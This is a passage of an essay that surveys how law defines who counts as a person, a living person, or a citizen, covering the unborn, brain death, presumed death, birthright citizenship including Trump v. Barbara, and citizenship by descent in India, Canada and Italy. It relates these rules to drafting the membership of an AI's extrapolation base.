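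The Court of Appeal had reasoned that a foetus is part of its mother, much as her arm is, so an intention to injure the mother was enough. Lord Mustill called this "wholly unfounded in fact", because a foetus has genes from both parents and is a distinct organism, though it depends completely on its mother. He also thought it a mistake to infer that whatever isn't a legal person must belong to someone who is. He considered the foetus "a unique organism" and thought that principles judges had developed for independent people were bound to mislead when applied to it.

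He rejected the murder charge on that basis. The prosecution needed to transfer the father's malice from the mother to the foetus, and then from the foetus to a child who did not yet exist, which stretched the legal fiction too far. *Premature baby's death not murder but manslaughter* (1997), The Independent's law report, explains that the father could still be guilty of manslaughter, which did not require an intention to harm this particular victim.

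*Vo v. France* raised the same question at the European Court of Human Rights. According to The Irish Times' *Court says issue of when life begins is domain of national authorities*, a doctor who had consulted the wrong patient's file tried to remove a contraceptive coil from Mrs Vo, who was pregnant. He pierced the amniotic sac and ended the pregnancy. A French lower court rejected her complaint of unintentional homicide. An appeal court accepted it, but France's highest appeals court overturned that decision in 1999 because a foetus was not legally a person. Mrs Vo argued that France had failed to protect the right to life of "everyone" under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

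When seventeen judges of the European Court of Human Rights heard *Vo v. France* (2004), the majority declined to say whether "everyone" in Article 2 included a foetus. They thought it "neither desirable, nor even possible" to answer that in the abstract, and Goldman (2020) identifies the lack of a European consensus as their chief reason for leaving the question to national legislatures. They added that even if Article 2 applied, an action for damages against the hospital would have been sufficient protection. Pichon, in *Does the Unborn Child Have a Right to Life?*, calls this answer insufficient. The complaint has some force, since a court that assumes a right for the sake of argument and finds no breach gives later claimants very little guidance.

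In a passage that the Global Health and Human Rights Database reproduces, the judges treated it as common ground that an embryo or foetus "belongs to the human race". They said that its capacity to become a person requires protection in the name of human dignity, but does not make it a person with a right to life. In a membership clause, "human being" would therefore exclude companies and rivers more reliably than "legal person", but it would not settle the status of the unborn. The clause would also have to specify birth or some other threshold.

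### Treating the unborn as born

Inheritance law deals with the same uncertainty by waiting. A Roman maxim, still used in many civil-law countries (those whose legal systems descend from Roman law), treats a conceived child as already born whenever this benefits the child. A man who dies while his wife is pregnant can therefore leave property to the unborn child. English common law had a similar rule. Blackstone wrote in 1765 that an infant in the womb is "supposed in law to be born for many purposes", including having a guardian and receiving an estate.

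The fiction reserves a place for the child among the heirs, but the benefit usually depends on a later live birth. If the child is stillborn, the family divides the estate as though there had never been another heir. This explains how the fiction could coexist for centuries with the rule that nobody can murder a foetus.

Waiting until birth to settle legal status works because a pregnancy ends within about nine months. But an embryo can stay frozen for decades and may never be placed in a womb.

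Health Law Weekly's *Alabama Supreme Court Holds Frozen Embryos Are Children Under Wrongful Death Statute* (2024) reports that in December 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into the cryogenic nursery of a fertility clinic in the same building and removed frozen embryos. The embryos did not survive, and three couples sued under the state's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act. The caption of the Supreme Court of Alabama's *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.* lists two of the plaintiffs as parents and next friends of "Embryo A and Embryo B".

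On 16 February 2024 the court ruled seven to two that the couples could proceed. According to the Federalist Society's *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, the majority held that the plain language of the Act covered frozen embryos, and that an amendment on the sanctity of unborn life, which voters added to the state constitution in 2018, would resolve any ambiguity the same way. The Federalist Society's *IVF and the Original Meaning of "Minor Child"* (2024) calls the ruling the first American decision to treat frozen embryos as children under a wrongful death statute.

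Alliance Defending Freedom's *In IVF Case, Alabama Supreme Court Protects Life from Conception* (2024) welcomed the ruling as "a victory for life". Verdict's *"Extrauterine Children" and Other Nonsense Wrought by the Fetal Personhood Movement* (2024) objected that it gave full personhood to embryos that had never been inside a uterus. Both probably overstate the ruling's scope. The judges were deciding who could sue under one statute, and embryos in Alabama still could not own property.

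The practical effect was still large. Piatt and Goldsmith (2024), in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine, P.C.*, note that doctors typically create several embryos because some will fail to implant or will miscarry. A clinic that risks a wrongful death claim for each one might well stop offering treatment. Alabama's legislators soon gave fertility providers immunity for the loss of embryos, without deciding whether an embryo is a child. California's legislators had also avoided the question of definition in 1970, when they changed the consequence that worried them.

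Applied to an extrapolation base, the inheritance rule would create an open-ended commitment to frozen embryos. A couple with ten embryos in storage would hold twelve places, and anyone who wanted more influence could store more embryos. A designer who wants to keep the rule could restrict it to pregnancies already under way on the reference date.

### Birth, viability and conception

The case for using birth as the legal threshold is mostly practical. A birth has a date and witnesses, and no advance in medicine will change whether it has happened. After birth, other people can also look after the child without doing anything to the mother's body, so the law can protect the child without overriding her. The main objection is that the baby hardly changes during birth, as the judges in *Chavez* pointed out in 1947, and it is hard to see why moving a few inches should make it a human being.

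Viability is meant to mark a change in the foetus itself, the point at which it could live apart from its mother. According to *Commonwealth vs. Michael L. Crawford*, a decision of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, judges there prefer to tell juries that viability means a reasonable likelihood of sustained survival outside the womb, "with or without artificial support". But survival is a matter of probability. In the English stabbing case, the baby's chances were negligible at 22 weeks, about 10% two weeks later and 50% by the time she was born. The chances also depend on the care available, so a foetus might be viable in Boston but not in a village without an incubator, and a working artificial womb could make every embryo viable. Burke would answer that the law ought to change when the facts do. That is reasonable for a court that sits every year, but awkward for a clause defining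 an AI's extrapolation base, because the clause is written only once.

People who favour conception can argue that it is the only one of the three lines that marks the start of an organism. Lord Hope, quoted in a summary of *Attorney-General's Reference (No 3 of 1994)*, described an embryo as "in reality a separate organism from the mother from the moment of its conception". On this view, everything after conception is the growth of an existing human being. The line also does not change with technology or differ between hospitals.

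Critics reply that an early embryo can still split into twins, which makes it odd to call it one individual, and that many embryos never implant. Neither point is decisive, because something can be one thing before it divides, and high mortality doesn't show that the dead were not human, since infant mortality was once high too. A more serious difficulty is that the embryo has no brain and lives inside a woman who has one, so any duty to protect it falls on her in a way that no duty to a newborn does.

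The National Catholic Register's *Abortion Distortion* describes a later Massachusetts case in which the court upheld two murder convictions against a man who stabbed his pregnant girlfriend to death, one for her and one for their unborn child. Pro-life critics asked how the same court could recognise a right to abortion. Defenders of the court can answer that the woman's consent makes the difference, as it does under California's statute. Consent explains why one act is lawful and the other is a crime, but not why the foetus is a "person" in only one of them. California's statute avoids this problem because it never calls the foetus a person.

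Unlike homicide law, CEV extrapolates from existing minds, and an embryo has none. To consult an embryo, the AI would have to invent an upbringing and ask the resulting adult, whose answer might depend on the upbringing chosen. The same is partly true of a newborn, as Yudkowsky's discussion of the six-month-old shows, so birth isn't a perfect cutoff either. But someone could believe that destroying an embryo is a terrible wrong and still doubt that it has any wishes to extrapolate.

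### One foetus under three laws

Suppose a woman is eight months pregnant with a girl on Census Day. Her husband died a few weeks ago and left everything to "my children", and she already has a son. That afternoon a careless driver hits her, and the girl dies in the womb.

| Law | What happens | If doctors had delivered her alive and she had died an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide, Massachusetts after *Cass* | The driver has killed a person | The same |
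| Homicide, California under the 1970 text | No murder, because there was no malice, and no manslaughter of a foetus | A possible manslaughter of a human being |
| Homicide, English common law | No homicide | A possible manslaughter |
| Inheritance | The son takes the whole estate | She may inherit half, which then passes to her own heirs |
| Census | Nobody counts her | She counts only if she was alive at the moment the census uses |

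An infant who lives for only an hour can be a homicide victim and can change who inherits half an estate. These rules can look arbitrary because each serves a different purpose. Homicide law is used to decide whether somebody did wrong, and inheritance law has to provide for children who will need support. Census officials need a total for a particular date, so they may leave out this infant, just as they would leave out a healthy girl born the morning after that date.

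An extrapolation base needs a fixed membership, as a census does, but its purpose is closer to that of an inheritance. Its members will have to live with what the AI does, and a child born the day after the cutoff will live with it longer than almost anyone. The inheritance rule would include her, though the list might have to stay open for up to nine months, while Yudkowsky's "billions as they exist today", read literally, would exclude her.

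### Two ways to be dead

Before ventilators, a person whose brain stopped working soon stopped breathing, and then their heart stopped. Machines can now keep a heart beating for a long time after the brain has failed. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law for American states, therefore defines a person as dead after either the irreversible loss of circulation and breathing or the irreversible loss of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem. Doctors apply both criteria by accepted medical standards.

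Courts have updated the law more readily for death than for birth. In *Cass*, the Massachusetts court cited its own 1977 decision that inflicting injuries which result in brain death is murder. In 1980 it had also dropped an ancient rule that a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day, because doctors could now trace the cause of a later death. Both changes followed the reasoning that most courts refused to apply to the foetus. One explanation is that redefining birth, unlike redefining death, may make demands on another person's body.

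The two criteria can still produce different answers. A patient with no brain function on a ventilator has a beating heart and warm skin, and some religious traditions regard such a patient as alive. New Jersey therefore forbids doctors to declare death on the brain criterion when doing so would violate the patient's religious beliefs. California has no such exemption, so a patient with the same scans may be legally dead in California and alive in New Jersey. Supporters of the exemption can argue that tests can show whether a brain has stopped functioning, but not whether that is the death of a person. Opponents worry that the exemption makes death depend on the patient's beliefs.

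An AI that consulted "everyone legally alive" would inherit this disagreement, and a patient's inclusion would depend on which hospital admitted them. Loss of brain function suits CEV better as a criterion than a stopped heart, because the AI would read the brain. A stopped heart would be relevant only if it had also destroyed the mind.

Both criteria contain the word "irreversible", which makes cryonics a hard case. Cryonics providers wait until a doctor has declared a client dead before freezing the body, since freezing a living person would kill him. The law therefore counts every cryonics patient as dead. Arbital's extrapolation base would include those whom a future technology could recover. If that technology ever worked, the loss would turn out to have been reversible, and a judge would have to decide whether the patient had been alive while frozen or had died and come back to life,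 which no existing rule about death has had to provide for.

### When the record is wrong

The closest the law comes to a dead person returning is a missing person who was presumed dead and turns out to be alive. When a man has been missing for years without news, a court can presume that he has died, so that his wife can remarry and his heirs can divide his property. This default rule serves the people left behind, who can't wait forever, and the presumption is almost no evidence of what happened to him. If he returns ten years later, officials can correct his status, but his heirs may have spent the money and his wife may have remarried.

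A legal system can also make it too hard to correct a declaration of death. If the law sets a deadline for reopening the declaration, a judge may have to rule that a man who returns too late is still legally dead. A clerk can also mark the wrong person as dead, and a relative who wants someone's land can bribe an official to record a false death. The victim then has to prove to the office that recorded his death that he is alive, and he may be unable to open a bank account or claim a pension until he does.

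These errors come from treating a register of deaths as the test of whether someone has died, when it is only evidence. If a membership clause is worded "alive on the reference date", an AI can disregard a false entry, whereas "not recorded as dead" leaves the decision to whoever keeps the records.

The clause still needs a default for people whose fate nobody knows. Courts lean towards presuming a long-missing person dead because their estate has to be settled, but a mistake has different consequences in an extrapolation base. Including one dead person by mistake adds one voice to about eight billion, while leaving out a living person takes away their only voice, so it seems better to presume that missing people are alive. The presumption should cover only people who can be shown to have existed, because otherwise a government could invent a million missing citizens.

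## Citizenship by place of birth

The birth that makes a child a legal person can also make the child a citizen, depending on where it happens. Under jus soli, Latin for "right of the soil", a person born in a country's territory is a citizen of that country. To apply this event rule, an official needs to know that the child was born alive, that the birth happened inside the territory, and that none of a short list of exceptions applies. The parents matter only if an exception concerns them.

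The classic statement of the rule is *Calvin's Case* (1608), in which English judges held that a man born in Scotland after James I had taken both the Scottish and English thrones was also his subject in England. Sir Edward Coke explained that a king owes protection to everyone born in his dominions, and they owe him allegiance in return, however "momentary and uncertain" their presence. The US Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026) relies heavily on Coke. In it, Chief Justice John Roberts gives the example of a foreign mother who gives birth in Britain and leaves with her child the next day. The child is a British subject. Roma children born in England were subjects too, although English law ordered their parents to leave on pain of imprisonment or death.

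Coke's exceptions followed from this exchange of protection for allegiance. The king still claimed Normandy but had lost it, so he could not protect children born there and they were not his subjects. The same was true of children born to enemies who had captured one of his castles. "Territory" therefore meant land that the king actually controlled. Ambassadors' children were also excluded, because the law treated an ambassador as if he had never left home.

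The birthplace rule rested on the theory that the king's authority came from God and that a subject could not renounce his allegiance. Americans rejected both ideas in 1776 but went on using birthplace to decide who belonged. In *Lynch v. Clarke* (1844), an inheritance dispute, a New York court held that even children born in the country to foreigners on a "temporary sojourn" were citizens.

### Dred Scott and the Fourteenth Amendment

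Dred Scott, an enslaved man, sued for his freedom in a federal court. In 1857 the Supreme Court ruled that he could not bring the case, because no descendant of slaves could be a citizen. Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that such people were born in the country and owed allegiance to its government, which was all that the common law required. He excluded them because, he argued, the Constitution's framers had never meant "citizens" to include them. Under the ruling, Massachusetts could recognise a freed man as its own citizen, but that would not make him a citizen of the United States.

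The Constitution used the word "citizen" many times without defining it, which left Taney free to add a condition about ancestry that appears nowhere in the text. A designer who tells an AI to consult "humanity" without defining the word would leave the same room for added conditions.

Congress tried to reverse the decision by statute. The Civil Rights Act of 1866 gave citizenship to anyone born in the country who was "not subject to any foreign power", except Native Americans who lived under tribal government and paid no taxes. President Andrew Johnson vetoed it, complaining that it would include the Chinese of the Pacific states and "the people called gypsies", and Congress overrode him. Opponents argued that a statute couldn't overturn a constitutional ruling, and supporters wanted to prevent later legislatures from changing the rule, so Congress wrote it into the Fourteenth Amendment,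 which the states ratified in 1868. The amendment's Citizenship Clause grants citizenship to all persons "born or naturalized in the United States, and subject to the jurisdiction thereof".

### John Elk and Wong Kim Ark

John Elk was born on a reservation to members of a Native American tribe, but later left the tribe and lived among the general public. In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), the Supreme Court held that he was not a citizen by birth, because he had owed "immediate allegiance" to his tribe when he was born. Under an event rule, how people live afterwards does not affect their status. This normally protects them, but it meant that Elk could not gain citizenship by birth by leaving his tribe. Congress ended the tribal exception by statute in 1924.

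Wong Kim Ark was born in San Francisco to Chinese parents, whom American law barred from becoming citizens. According to Just Security, both sides in his case agreed that the Citizenship Clause largely wrote the earlier law of citizenship into the Constitution, with a correction for people of African descent. They disagreed about whether that law had included the English rule. In 1898 the Supreme Court ruled six to two that it had, and that Wong was a citizen.

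The Court recognised four exceptions:

- children of foreign sovereigns or their ministers
- children born on foreign public ships
- children of enemies during a hostile occupation
- children of members of Native American tribes

However, the Court's summary of its decision described Wong's parents as having "a permanent domicil and residence" in the United States. A person's domicile is their permanent legal home, where they live and intend to stay. Later lawyers could cite those words to argue that the ruling covered only the children of settled parents.

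### Trump v. Barbara

On 20 January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order that used this argument. It would have denied citizenship to children born in the United States whose mothers were in the country unlawfully, or lawfully but temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or a lawful permanent resident. JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* reports that the order never came into force. A federal court in New Hampshire blocked it and in July 2025 certified a nationwide class of the children it would affect. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld that decision.

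The case depended on the meaning of four words in the Citizenship Clause, "subject to the jurisdiction". All nine justices agreed that these words exclude diplomats' children and that in 1868 they also excluded children born into the tribes. The justices disagreed about why, and so about whom else the words might exclude.

Roberts, writing for five justices, read "jurisdiction" as the power to govern. He relied on an 1812 opinion in which Chief Justice John Marshall said that a nation has complete power within its own territory but waives part of it out of respect for foreign sovereigns, mostly for their ambassadors. Private visitors who come for "business or caprice" get no such exemption, because it would let them break the law freely. Tourists and people who entered the country illegally have to obey American law, so their children born in the country are subject to American jurisdiction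 and are citizens. Roberts added that the clause does not contain the words "mother", "father", "lawful" and "temporary", which are used throughout the order.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh also voted against the order, but only because it violated a statute. Congress copied the four words into its nationality laws in 1940 and 1952, decades after the Court had interpreted them in Wong's case, so he presumed that Congress had adopted that interpretation. He would have let Congress change the statute. He thought judges could recognise new constitutional exceptions that resemble the old ones and respond to developments such as mass illegal immigration, just as they apply the right of free speech to the internet, which nobody foresaw in 1791. He argued that in all four old exceptions the parents were citizens of some other nation and not of the United States. Roberts replied that this principle would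 also exclude Wong Kim Ark, whom Kavanaugh accepts as a citizen, which is a serious problem because the principle is meant to explain Wong's case.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, would have required the child's parents to be domiciled in the United States. In the nineteenth century, a government could impose personal taxes only on people domiciled in its territory, and its law governed their marriages and estates. Thomas quotes several courts that described such people as "subject to the jurisdiction" of their home government. He argues that many writers mentioned only birthplace because few pregnant women crossed an ocean for a short visit, so a child's birthplace was a good guide to where its parents lived. The explanation is plausible, but Roberts found no source between 1776 and 1868 that defined allegiance at birth by domicile.

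Domicile is also hard to prove. Tyler (2026), in *Once More the Supreme Court Upholds Birthright Citizenship*, points out that disputes about it in civil cases often need long trials, and asks how officials would determine domicile for more than 3.5 million babies a year. Even Gorsuch had doubts about how the test would apply to parents who had lived in the country for years without permission. The law assumes everyone is domiciled somewhere, and he asked where these parents were domiciled if not in the United States.

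Justice Samuel Alito proposed that a child must owe allegiance to the United States alone. He took this from the phrase "not subject to any foreign power" in the 1866 Act, whose author told the Senate that the new wording meant "Not owing allegiance to anybody else." A child whom Mexico automatically makes a Mexican national owes duties to Mexico and would fail the test. Tyler objects that the same is true of children whose parents immigrated lawfully. The test would also make American citizenship depend on foreign law. If Mexico stopped passing its nationality to children born abroad, more babies born in Texas would become Americans although no American law had changed.

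The three readings give different answers about whom the Constitution makes a citizen:

| Parents of a child born in the United States | Roberts | Thomas | Alito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | Citizen | Not a citizen | Not a citizen if another country automatically claims the child |
| People who settled there unlawfully | Citizen | Disputed; Gorsuch had doubts about excluding the child | Not a citizen if another country automatically claims the child |
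| Lawful settlers barred from naturalizing, like Wong's parents | Citizen | Citizen | Citizen, because the parents did all they could to become Americans |
| Foreign diplomats | Not a citizen | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |

The tribal exception is the hardest part of the history for Roberts to explain. Congress had applied federal criminal law to many offences on tribal land since 1817, so tribal members were at least partly subject to American power, yet their children were not citizens. Roberts answers that the United States had ceded part of its jurisdiction to the tribes, as it does to foreign sovereigns. This account of the tribes' status is reasonable, but it means some people can be partly subject to a country's jurisdiction, and the dissenters wanted to say the same about tourists.

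Much of this argument arose because the clause describes in general terms the people it excludes. Alito remarks that if it had named its exceptions, "our job would be easy". Anyone drafting a similar rule for an extrapolation base could list the exceptions. Kavanaugh's opinion suggests that the drafter should also say whether the list is closed, since an interpreter may otherwise add to it by analogy.

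The ruling has not ended the political dispute. Tyler reports that Vice President J.D. Vance responded on television, "We've just gotta keep fighting." She counts the vote as six to three on the statute and five to four on the Constitution, although the majority opinion decides only the constitutional question. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), a briefing for legislators dated 13 August, notes that Congress could write the ruling into the nationality statute or propose a constitutional amendment to override it. An amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. The ordinary statute that Kavanaugh invited would now be unconstitutional, at least until a justice who disagrees replaces one of the five in the majority.

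A narrower reading could also have affected people who were already citizens. The government told the Court that it would apply the order only to future births. But a court that adopts a new reading of an 1868 text holds that the text always had that meaning, so some people would never have been constitutionally entitled to the citizenship they grew up with. Alito thought that many of them had a strong moral claim to stay and that Congress should deal with their situation, which would have left them dependent on legislators for something they had thought was theirs by right.

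### Ships, aircraft, embassies and islands

Jus soli is clear for nearly every birth, and most of the unclear cases depend on what counts as "territory". In an American harbour, the exception for foreign public ships covers a foreign warship but not a foreign cruise ship, so a baby born to a passenger on the cruise ship is American. American officials don't treat a private ship on the high seas as American soil, even if it flies the American flag, so a baby born on board must qualify for citizenship some other way.

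A country's territory includes the airspace above it. A baby born to Canadian parents on a flight from Toronto to Mexico City could therefore be an American citizen if the plane was over Texas at the time. Birth takes time, as the California judges in *Chavez* recognised, and an airliner travelling about 15 kilometres a minute could cross a border during it. The baby's citizenship could then depend on exactly when the birth was complete.

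Embassies remain part of the host country's territory, so a birth in the American embassy in Paris is not a birth in the United States. A tourist who gave birth in a foreign embassy in Washington would have an American baby. A foreign ambassador's child born in a Washington hospital would not be American, because the exception for diplomats' children depends on the parent's status, not on the building.

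American Samoa is a harder case. *Supreme Court strikes down Trump’s birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* (Bomboy, 2026) includes children born there and on nearby Swains Island among those whom birthright citizenship still leaves out. They are American "nationals", who owe allegiance to the United States and can live there but are not citizens by birth. The United States plainly has the power to govern them, so on Roberts's reading they are subject to its jurisdiction. The question is whether the islands are "in the United States".

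Courts that have refused to extend the clause to American Samoa have drawn on the Insular Cases, early twentieth-century rulings that treated some overseas possessions as belonging to the country but not fully part of it. In her concurring opinion in *Barbara*, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson lists those rulings among the times the Supreme Court broke the Fourteenth Amendment's promise. However, American Samoa's own government has opposed automatic citizenship, partly because it fears this would threaten local rules on communal land. Coke considered only whether the king had control, so by his standard American Samoans would have become subjects long ago, regardless of their wishes.

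### Why other countries narrowed the rule

Alito notes that the United Kingdom has abandoned the British rule, as have Australia and New Zealand, and that Canada is the only other affluent country where birth alone is enough for citizenship.

The old British rule suited an empire whose people all owed allegiance to one Crown. By the time of the British Nationality Act 1981, Parliament had spent two decades restricting immigration from former colonies, and it wanted citizenship to match the right to live in Britain. Under the Act, a baby born in the United Kingdom is a citizen only if a parent is a citizen or settled there. Australia made a similar change in 1986, when its government wanted to stop people who had overstayed their visas from using an Australian-born child to argue against deportation.

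Both countries also give the child a second route to citizenship. Someone born in Australia who lives there until age ten becomes a citizen automatically, and someone who does the same in Britain can register as one. These rules admit the children whom a strict parental test treats worst, those who have never known another home, but leave them without citizenship until they are ten.

Ireland narrowed its birthplace rule because parents could use it to gain the right to live in another country. As part of the 1998 Northern Ireland peace settlement, Ireland's constitution guaranteed Irish nationality to anyone born on the island, including in Northern Ireland, which is part of the United Kingdom. Mrs Chen, a Chinese citizen who wanted to live in Britain, travelled to Belfast to have her baby. The child had no claim to British citizenship, because neither parent was settled in the United Kingdom,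 but she was Irish by birth and therefore a citizen of the European Union. In 2004 the European Court of Justice held that the child could live in Britain, since her family could support her, and that her mother could stay to look after her because the child's right would otherwise be useless.

The court was right that a small child's citizenship is worth little if officials can remove the parent. Roberts mentions an Irish pauper whom Massachusetts deported in 1855 with her American-born infant, even though people at the time acknowledged that the infant was a citizen.

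Irish voters had changed their constitution by a large majority that June, a few months before the court ruled. Supporters cited the pending Chen case and said women were travelling to Ireland late in pregnancy to obtain citizenship for their children. Opponents disputed how often this happened. A child of foreign parents now generally qualifies only if one parent has lived lawfully on the island for three of the previous four years.

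A change of this kind deals with strategic births, but it does so by making everyone else's citizenship harder to prove. A birth certificate is no longer enough on its own, so the child must also prove a parent's immigration status on the day of the birth, perhaps decades later and after the parent has died.

### Is birthplace a good test?

In *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), the legal scholar Ayelet Shachar compares citizenship at birth to inherited property. A baby born on one side of a border may be far richer, safer and healthier than a baby born a mile away, though neither has done anything to deserve the difference. She proposes that rich countries pay a levy to help people born elsewhere, and that citizenship should depend more on a person's real connections to a society.

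Folarin Balogun's case shows how arbitrary birthplace can be. Tyler recounts that Balogun's mother was visiting her sister in New York in 2001 when an airline refused to let her board her flight home because her pregnancy was too advanced. Balogun was born in the city, and in 2026 he played for the United States at the World Cup. If Trump's order had been in force in 2001, Balogun would not have been a citizen.

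Shachar's criticism applies at least as strongly to citizenship by descent, which passes the advantage down a family, so it is a poor reason to make a child's status depend on the parents', as Britain did. A rule based on years of residence would address the criticism better, though officials could not apply it to a newborn.

Alito objects that a woman can come to the United States only to give birth, then raise the child in a hostile country to hate Americans, and the child can still enter the United States freely and travel on its passport. He also thinks it unfair that this child is a citizen immediately while lawful applicants wait for years. The unfairness is real, but he does not say how many mothers come for this purpose. He cites a Pew Research Center estimate that 9% of American births in 2023 were to mothers who were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, but that group also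 includes students, temporary workers and families who have lived there for decades.

An extrapolation base that is fixed only once can avoid the problem by using a date in the past, which a country can't do because it has to admit each new generation. If the base also included people everywhere on Earth, nobody would gain by travelling to give birth, and Shachar's complaint about borders would no longer apply.

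The main practical argument for citizenship by birthplace is that birthplace is easy to prove. A clerk can check a birth certificate without investigating anyone's intentions. Abandoned babies need a separate default rule, and some people have no papers, but a test of domicile or allegiance would require the same proof of birth plus further evidence.

The rule leaves so little to judgment that a government also finds it hard to bend. During the Second World War, a lawsuit challenged the birthright citizenship of Japanese Americans, whom the government was then imprisoning because of their ancestry. Tyler notes that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. Within weeks, the same justices unanimously upheld military measures against Japanese Americans, who remained citizens but were not protected from imprisonment by that status.

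## Citizenship by descent and from a founding roll

A child can also inherit citizenship. Under jus sanguinis, Latin for "right of blood", a child is a citizen if a parent was a citizen when the child was born, wherever the birth took place. Most countries use this rule in some form, often alongside a birthplace rule.

The rule for citizenship by descent is recursive. To show that Anna is a citizen, an official has to show that her mother was one, which depends in the same way on the mother's parents. Like any lineage rule, it needs first members who qualify on some other ground. The citizens are then everyone in this founding group and every child of a citizen.

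Defining humanity by descent raises the same problem. "A human being is a child of human beings" is correct for nearly everyone alive, but our ancestors became human gradually, and no generation was clearly the first. A designer could avoid this problem by starting with the people alive on a reference date, roughly as new states do.

### India's founding clause

India's constitution came into force on 26 January 1950, less than three years after Britain divided its Indian empire into India and Pakistan. Article 5, which the Ministry of External Affairs' *Part II Citizenship* reproduces, made a person a citizen "at the commencement of this Constitution" if they had their domicile in India and either had been born there, had a parent born there, or had ordinarily lived there for at least the previous five years.

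The condition about parents depends on where they were born, not on whether they were citizens, so unlike a descent rule it doesn't need an earlier generation of Indian citizens. A woman born in London to a father born in Madras was an Indian citizen in 1950 if she had settled in Bombay. A Scottish engineer who had lived in Calcutta for six years and meant to stay was also a citizen.

Domicile was an awkward test for refugees, so article 6 set special terms for people who had come from Pakistan. They, a parent or a grandparent had to have been born in undivided India. Those who arrived before 19 July 1948 also had to have lived in India since, while later arrivals had to register with an official. Article 7 excluded most people who had left for Pakistan after 1 March 1947, unless they came back with a permit to resettle. Two brothers from the same village could therefore have different citizenships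 because they crossed the new border at different times.

An earlier version of article 5 drew the boundary differently, including people domiciled in India who had a grandparent born in Burma, Ceylon or Malaya. The People's Archive of Rural India's *Articles 5-11 (Part II) in the Constituent Assembly of India Debates* explains that the final articles define only who was a citizen on the day the constitution began and leave later rules to Parliament. An AI designer could likewise write one clause for the people alive on the reference date and another for anyone who joins them later. A mistake in the founding clause would still have lasting effects, because a wrongly excluded founder would have no membership to pass on.

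### How many generations

In 2025 Canada loosened its limit on citizenship by descent, while Italy introduced one.

Canada had allowed citizenship to pass only to the first generation born abroad. If a couple born in Toronto had a daughter in Paris, she was Canadian, but a child she later had in Paris was not. In December 2023 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice found parts of this limit unconstitutional. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-3* (2025), ministers did not appeal because they recognised that the law had unacceptable results for such families.

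The replacement took effect on 15 December 2025. The Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Citizenship Act (2025)* (2025) gives citizenship to people born abroad before that date to a citizen parent. For later births, a parent who was also born abroad must have a "substantial connection" to Canada, which the Government of Canada puts at a total of 1,095 days in Canada before the child's birth. A son born to the Parisian daughter in 2020 is Canadian even if she has never visited Canada, but for a son born in 2026 to be Canadian, she must have spent three years there before his birth. Citizenship still depends on ancestry, but each generation born abroad must now also spend time in Canada to pass it on to children born abroad.

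Italy had no generational limit. *Sentenza n. 63* (2026), a judgment of Italy's constitutional court, traces this to the civil code of 1865, which let citizenship pass indefinitely through the male line. Only about 2% of the population could vote at the time, so the number of citizens living abroad had little effect on Italian politics.

In 1912 Italian legislators had to decide whether children who also acquired citizenship of the country where they were born would remain Italian. Vittorio Scialoja proposed that they lose their Italian citizenship on reaching adulthood unless they declared that they wanted to keep it. Vittorio Polacco proposed that they keep it unless they renounced it, and his version became law. Few people renounce a citizenship they don't know they have, so the default decided the status of nearly all of them. More than 16.5 million Italians emigrated between 1876 and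 1925, and the government now estimates that over 60 million people are of Italian descent, about as many as live in Italy.

Italy's decree of 28 March 2025, which parliament converted into law that May, treats a person born abroad who holds another citizenship as never having acquired Italian citizenship, even if they were born before the decree. It exempts anyone who had applied, or had an appointment to apply, by 23:59 Rome time on 27 March. It also exempts anyone with a parent or grandparent who holds only Italian citizenship, or did at death, and anyone with a parent who lived in Italy for two continuous years after becoming Italian and before the child's birth.

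Eight Venezuelans challenged the law. They descend from a man born in Turin in 1837 who became Italian when the country unified in 1861 and later emigrated. They filed their claim on 28 March 2025, one day after the deadline. A court in Rome had recognised other descendants of the same man in 2023, so members of the same family got opposite results because they filed at different times.

The constitutional court ruled against the Venezuelan claimants. It accepted that the law was retroactive but said the law prevented citizenship from arising rather than revoking it. It also gave the claimants' expectations limited weight, because no official had recognised them as Italian and they had never been able to use an Italian citizen's rights. This reasoning comes close to making registration the test of membership. The claimants argued that they had been Italian since birth and that recognition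 would only confirm it. Their account of the old law seems better, since Italy's highest ordinary court had described citizenship by descent as a permanent status that someone could prove at any time.

Its argument for applying the new limit to people already born is stronger. A rule that covered only future births would have left tens of millions of potential citizens unaffected. The Turin judge who referred the case suggested giving them a reasonable period to apply. That would have been fairer to people who had relied on the old law, but it would also have admitted many people the reform was meant to exclude.

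The court also thought citizens should share the burdens and benefits of the decisions they take part in. Italians abroad gained their own seats in parliament in the early 2000s, so people with no connection to Italy beyond citizenship could decide who governed it. This is a good reason for a country to limit inherited citizenship. But the same reasoning would give everyone on Earth a claim to take part in an extrapolation base, because nobody could avoid the effects of a superintelligence's decisions by living abroad.

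The reform's future is uncertain. On 23 July 2026 the constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the reform complies with EU law, since an Italian citizen is also an EU citizen. In a press notice, the Corte costituzionale's *Rinvio pregiudiziale interpretativo alla Corte di giustizia in ordine alla preclusione originaria* (2026), the judges stand by their earlier view but accept that only the European court can interpret EU law definitively. A lawyer for descendants instead told Buckley (2026), in *The global battle for Italian citizenship rights just got a potential lifeline*, that the referral was "a confession that they made a mistake in March". A court in Avellino has since referred another case, according to Jornal do Comércio's *Cidadania italiana volta à Justiça europeia e mantém famílias em alerta* (2026). Legal 500's *Italian Citizenship By Descent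 And The EU Court* (2026) still described the European ruling as pending in November.

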